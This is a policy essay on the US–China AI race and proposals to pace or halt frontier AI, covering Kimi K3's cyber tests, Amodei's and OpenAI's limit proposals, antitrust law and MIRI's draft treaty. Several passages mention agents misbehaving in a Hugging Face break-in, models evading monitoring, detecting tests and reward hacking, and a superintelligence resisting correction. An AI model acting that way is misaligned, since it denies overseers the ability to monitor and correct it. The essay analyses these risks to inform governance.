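The choice of test mattered even more when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The model beat its best American rivals in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as resetting the race overnight. A week later, the British and American government institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested models on 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the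 Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The testers had switched off safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability, so the public versions would have been harder to misuse. By mid-September, newer models had pushed Kimi K3 from third to ninth in one general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

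Estimates also differ on whether the gap is growing. In the spring the American centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre, as a government body, probably has a political agenda, and notes that an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. However, the centre relied partly on private tests, which developers cannot train their models to pass. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025 (The Decoder reported both figures). Its estimate covers open models from any country, so they could be catching up even as the gap between the United States and China widens.

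More recent figures suggest China has lost ground. In late November, Artificial Analysis gave the best public American model 65 points and the best Chinese model 47, though it had recently changed its method. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the lag at up to nine months, and attributes the change to tighter rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation. It also cites an Epoch AI comparison of two slightly older models that found a six-to-seven-month gap.

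The most defensible estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months on broad tests. Even this short lag means a large gap in ability, because models' time horizons grow almost fourfold in seven months at METR's latest doubling rate.

### What China appears to be aiming for

The United States and China may want different things from AI, even if their technology is similar. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan focuses on using AI throughout industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's current Five-Year Plan mentions general AI, but only says that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably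 require.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, but their funding does not match that ambition. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, argues that an AGI would have to interact with the physical world.

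China also has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*, from September 2025, cites a forecast that China's main maker of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, would produce enough in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's processors. Huawei was promising a single computing cluster with more than 520,000. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of computing power, so the shortage has probably continued.

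The chip shortage makes it harder to tell what China wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, including its strong industry and plentiful specialised data. With fewer chips and less capital, she argues, it would not make sense for Chinese developers to put everything into scale. But if scarcity explains the policy, the policy could change when chips become available. The evidence rules out a symmetrical race to superintelligence today, but it does not show whether China has chosen to stay out of one or still lacks the chips and capital to enter.

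Xi's calls for human oversight raise a similar doubt. In July he said that "human wisdom and international consensus" should always guide AI, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). He may mean it, but a country that is behind in AI also stands to gain if the country ahead slows down.

### How China received the September proposals

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September called for slower AI development, but Beijing did not welcome it, which suggests that slowing American developers may not be Beijing's main aim. The essay also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and supported keeping restrictions on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which he said would disrupt global governance of AI.

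The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color, its editorial objected to bans on chip sales, action against distillation, and stronger security against the theft of model weights. The last objection is odd, since better security would also protect the public from criminals. The newspaper also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" over AI, so it accepted that the danger exists.

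Chen, the security minister, was more worried about American capability. He wrote that certain nations and organisations could now "rapidly discover vulnerabilities at scale", and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. His concern has a factual basis, because American models did much better than Kimi K3 in the institutes' hacking tests.

These officials objected to the terms of the proposal more than to slower development itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that Beijing's obvious question was what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to compute. A commentary from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes continued competition as given and argues for a political framework to keep it from becoming a confrontation.

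Some engineers reacted more angrily than the diplomats. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu reasoned that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same systems anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that Zhang calls abhorrent. Online comments from Chinese technologists were overwhelmingly supportive, though they are not a representative sample. Liu's reasoning closely resembles the American argument for staying ahead of China, with the countries reversed.

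Zhang argues that each side misreads the other's motives. Political analysts in Beijing look for commercial interests or a coordinated plot behind Amodei's words and miss that he believes them. Chinese technologists, who had thought they shared their American colleagues' outlook, increasingly conclude that the Americans are driven by hostility to China.

### A race made by talking about one

Some researchers think the mistaken belief that countries are in an AI race could start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that either an actual race or talk of one could encourage developers to neglect safety or increase the risk of conflict. They saw some basis for such talk, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambitions.

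Scharre describes how military officials who believe a rival is about to field a system may skip tests to get theirs out first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline and not from a foreign rival, so the case shows that haste can be dangerous, but not that fear of a rival causes it.

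Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took the argument further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). An article in Transformer, written by one of his co-authors on a later paper, quotes him calling the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Decisive strategic advantage means a lead so great that no rival could ever challenge it. As some evidence of how this could happen, the article cites a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, who complained that the first line of the American AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to change Chinese policy.

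The usual historical comparison is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when the United States rushed to build missiles because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Soviet Union was not ahead, and the build-up gave Soviet leaders a real American lead to fear. Similarly, if the United States wrongly believes that China is racing to build superintelligence, it could speed up and give China a reason to start racing.

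The comparison is weaker on capability. Satellite photographs eventually let the United States count Soviet missiles, but anyone can already download many Chinese models and test them. These tests show that Chinese developers are within a year of the frontier. Any fiction would therefore be about China's purpose, which is harder to check from outside.

Many people also gain from the claim that the United States and China are in an arms race. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. According to the same Transformer article, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded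 this was a sales pitch. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead.

The claim that the two countries are in a race can still be true even if the people making it profit from it, and companies draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants to restrict chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Chinese institutions also benefit from the claim. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) prominently reported the 3% figure as the smallest gap on record. Before trade talks in 2025, Chinese companies and regulators announced that the country hardly needed Nvidia's chips, which Transformer interprets as a tactic to get better ones.

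### What a rival's capability justifies

Those who believe the two countries are in a race can reply that nobody in the US government knows what China's leaders intend, and that intentions change. Jervis observed that governments in general cannot bind their successors. China's leaders could decide next year to pool the country's chips in one project, perhaps in secret. On this view, the United States should prepare for what China is able to do, regardless of its published plans.

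This argument supports some precautions better than others. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a simulated network. That is a good reason to test Chinese models and repair weak networks, even if China has no hostile intentions. It is a weaker reason to develop American models faster, because each advance also shows competitors what to copy, as Arbel and Tokson argue.

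They concede one possible exception, which is that a small lead could become permanent if self-improving AI systems made progress exponential. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still limit growth. In November, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met its own threshold for automated research, which describes a doubling of the pace of progress. This makes the exception more urgent, though such a doubling would be far from a permanent lead.

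A government that judges its rival only by capability also has no clear point at which it can feel safe. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and worry about hidden advantages that no test could rule out. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American models that are better at hacking than China's. If each government assumes the worst about what the other could do, both will keep building even if neither wants a race.

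### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence on whether the two militaries are in an arms race would be yearly figures for each country's spending on AI weapons. An arms race would be likely if spending in both countries grew by well over 10% a year and increases in one repeatedly followed increases in the other. The case would be stronger if planning documents cited the rival's programme as the reason, or if one military decided to remove a human from some step in the use of weapons soon after the other had done so.

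If China is racing to build superintelligence, the way it uses its chips should show it. If the government took computing power away from ordinary businesses and gave it to one or two developers for very large training runs, the claim that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy would be hard to defend. That claim would be much stronger if China obtained many more chips and still used most of them in factories and hospitals, because a chip shortage could no longer explain the choice.

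If each side races because it expects the other to race, restraint should also spread. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 might have tested this, but Zhipu was short of chips, so its postponed releases are poor evidence either way. A better test would be whether a Chinese developer with enough chips for a larger model started training it while its American rivals were holding back.

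## Slowing the leading companies by shared rules

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could speed up AI progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

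Pacing limits how fast the most capable models improve, whereas a pause temporarily stops them from improving. If time horizons now double every 3.6 months, a pacing rule might stretch that to eight months, while a pause would hold them where they are. The two overlap in practice because many pacing proposals would forbid a company to improve its models beyond a certain level of ability until its safeguards were good enough. A company that could not meet that condition would have to stop.

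### What the signatories agree on

The signatories included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. According to a count reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the employee totals come from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The letter therefore shows strong support among leaders, but it gives little evidence of what most employees think, since the large majority did not sign.

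The signatories also disagreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, writing that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down.

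They could all sign because the letter was about being able to slow down later. Mowshowitz considers this wording masterful because it attracted people who thought it was not yet time to slow down. But it also means nobody can cite the 1,171 names in support of a particular rule. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly cautious terms, saying that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

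### Amodei's three steps

Less than seven weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

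Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, and researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can study how. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to host embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A company can do this without an agreement with its rivals, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, according to Alberto in *The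 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, while those who earned as much would depend on the company's own funders. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

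In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei partly addresses this by asking for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. How they would be paid remains open. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its risk report, so outside reviewers can be critical, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. A public agency that hired the evaluators and billed the companies would further reduce the conflict of interest, though it would still have to compete with the companies' salaries.

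In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, written by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, gives an example of a checkpoint. A model that could exploit software weaknesses at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could release it or develop it further. The companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product.

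The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, as far as the democracies can verify compliance. Until then, Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so he wants to keep that lead as large as possible through export controls on chips. This plan has a gap, because he hopes for an extra year or two but Chinese models are only about six to nine months behind on broad tests.

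ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The article concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate of 13 to 14 months is much less certain than the current gap, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would do without American work to follow.

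### Five principles for a law

By November Amodei had moved from agreements between companies towards legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. His proposed law would cover only frontier developers and would have five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
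- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period.
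- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could stop a company from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

The waiting period is the most specific of these. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model on 1 March and the period is 90 days. It could use the model for safety research immediately, but until 30 May its staff would have to use the old model to help develop the next one. At METR's latest doubling time, a delay of 60 to 90 days would mean the models helping with development had time horizons about a third to nearly a half shorter than those of the newest models.

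Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and systems able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid that version by improving its models in many small steps.

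Lifland supports the first three principles and calls the waiting period promising, but thinks the whole package is too weak. He thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn with confidence how to align superintelligence. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei has to assume, and asserts without argument, that careful engineering and moderate caution will reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Amodei in effect replies that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which no rule about speed can settle.

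Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what the government should limit. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies spend on AI research. An inspector can count compute, whereas a judgement that safeguards are good enough will be open to dispute, especially when models can tell that they are being tested. Amodei prefers thresholds based on models' abilities. One reason to agree with him is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report. California's SB 53 uses that figure to define a frontier model. Lifland's cap would avoid this problem because it would apply to all of a company's research rather than to single training runs, but more efficient methods would still weaken it over time.

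Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. But in the autumn Anthropic had given Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin argues that the draft would also have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. Amodei's essay is more demanding than the draft on both counts, so the bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support in the next Congress will be better evidence of the company's position than either document.

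### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It therefore wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would base the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

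Companies that agree to a shared limit need a common way to measure it, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it reads and writes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a model predicts three tokens in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

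Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models give the correct token an average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

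His main argument for using loss as the measure is that it has kept falling as models improved, while tests of particular skills go out of date and nobody can write a test for an unforeseen ability. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a specified milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

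Pachocki also lists weaknesses. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which other companies cannot see, and each company trains on different data. Some text is impossible to predict, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach this floor, smaller changes in the loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so successive limits would have to be closer together. Perplexity also does not compare models with people, so somebody would still have to decide at what perplexity a model is too far ahead of them.

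Perplexity's main weakness as the basis for a limit is that it measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports them, support his argument. The last column gives the score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

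| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously.

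Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. A developer might leave some kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them later to keep the measured loss above the limit. Even an honest company would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

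Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also add embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. The two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests, since OpenAI never proposed perplexity as the only test. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretraining can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which supports Pachocki's concern about pretraining. Loss could therefore still serve as an early warning that a company should repeat its other tests, even if it is a poor basis for setting a limit.

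### When slowing down together breaks the law

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break competition law, whatever their reasons. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal without considering any justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

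An agreement that nobody will start a large training run before July could fall into the first group, because it would delay customers' access to better models. Holland & Knight advise that courts would view an agreement to slow down together very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Safety is a weak defence on its own. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. But according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already protects restrictions which a legitimate joint project needs.

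The legal risk is real enough to affect what companies do. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and publicly supporting an essay may not be enough to show that.

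AI developers that agreed on a safety standard could treat it as a maximum, as carmakers did with emissions law. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined the carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), who are not allies of the administration, also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

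The companies' best answer to accusations of regulatory capture is that a limit on the most capable models restrains the leaders first and gives smaller rivals time to catch up. This answer works for limits on capability but less well for audits and embedded evaluators, whose cost would be hardest to bear for a new company that had just reached the frontier. It does not answer the accusation that the companies are forming a cartel, because two leaders that agreed to slow down could also save money by competing less.

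Many specialists think the companies can manage without an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a precedent from 2014, when the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance could let AI developers warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop a product or when to release it, which is what pacing requires. Guidance also covers only how the agencies intend to act, and would not prevent subscribers from suing.

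An exemption that covered pacing would therefore have to come from Congress. It would have to specify what companies could agree on, such as the size of training runs or the use of models in AI research, and exclude prices, customers and wages. To meet Sacks's objection, a public agency would have to approve and supervise each agreement, newcomers would need a right to join on equal terms, and the exemption would have to expire unless Congress renewed it. The exemption would also have to protect companies that complied from lawsuits by private parties and states.

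Amodei's proposed law would avoid much of this difficulty. If the government orders every developer to wait 90 days, the companies that obey have not made an agreement with each other. The law would also partly address Karpf's complaint that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, because an elected legislature would set the limits. However, the companies would still know far more than the legislators about what those limits should be.

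### What the companies have done so far

By early December 2026 the leading companies had adopted several measures individually but had not agreed on any common limit. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators and that OpenAI had announced it would allow them in some form. Both had published their pretraining losses, which developers normally keep secret. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity in the standards meetings the companies promised to hold under the White House Accord.

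Anthropic has also adopted a short version of the waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to continue them.

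The six-week postponement of the next model's pretraining received the most attention but may slow AI development the least. Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous abilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the training run can start with better methods. He expects that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

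Anthropic's stock-market listing has made people more suspicious of these announcements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, as a risk to investors. Five weeks later, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct. The shares rose by about 7% that day, but index funds also had to buy them at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the essay.

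The prospectus supports the company as well as its critics. A false statement in it could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, and investors had a chance to learn of it before they bought. Karpf thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, so a company could make that choice. Sincere concern and commercial interest can both motivate the same announcement, and outsiders cannot separate them by reading it.

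They also cannot check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. Nor can they check the 14-day wait, because the company itself decides which research is on abilities and must wait, and which is on safety and may go ahead. An embedded evaluator with access to training schedules and records of how staff use each model could check both.

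## An international halt and how it would be checked

Pacing would let the most capable models keep improving. Some researchers want governments to stop that improvement until somebody knows how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

Engineers build an AI model by running an automatic process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, not by writing its behaviour line by line. Afterwards, nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers or rewrite them by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve this problem before they build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also expect no second chance, since a superintelligence with the wrong aims could stop people from correcting it. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence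 Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of this danger.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argues that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to break an agreement that its rivals were keeping. But a single government that rejected the claim could doom the rest, so the agreement would have to cover every country able to build such a system. MIRI's researchers estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might last a couple of years without wider enforcement.

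People can support a halt without being certain of disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept from other technologies, such as nuclear power. That is a good argument for drastic action, but someone who accepts the 10% figure could still prefer pacing. A halt lasting decades makes sense only if a shorter delay would leave too much of the risk.

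### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's text has 15 articles and borrows heavily from arms-control treaties. It limits training, chips and research.

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. This is a hundredth of California's SB 53 threshold for a frontier model, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Further training of existing models could use at most 10²³ operations. For a new model between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only methods from an approved list, and get written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller training runs would need no permission.

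Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The research ban would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

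A technical body would coordinate the inspections and answer to an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. If the council suspected a hidden site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, which is a serious gap because either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's executive council vote against it. Each country would also use its own satellites and spies, but these cannot always show what is inside a building.

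A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, even in a country that never signed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's researchers put this in writing because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The threat might deter a small country, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so carrying it out against either could start a catastrophic war.

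The agreement has no end date. The proposal suggests that leaders might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed on which methods work. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

### Plan A lets AI keep advancing

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival design called Plan A. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

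Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. They then cap how capable models may be and raise the cap together, so companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek can keep training and selling better models. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these models then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AI systems monitor them and network connections are too slow for anyone to copy out their weights. Superintelligence follows around 2040, once the alignment work has succeeded.

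The two designs differ most on whether more capable AI would help solve the problem. MIRI's draft would hold new models below the level of 2025, while Plan A would permit an enormous advance so that the models could help. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people who rely on AI for alignment research to settle on wrong answers. He hopes the attempt would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to shut everything down.

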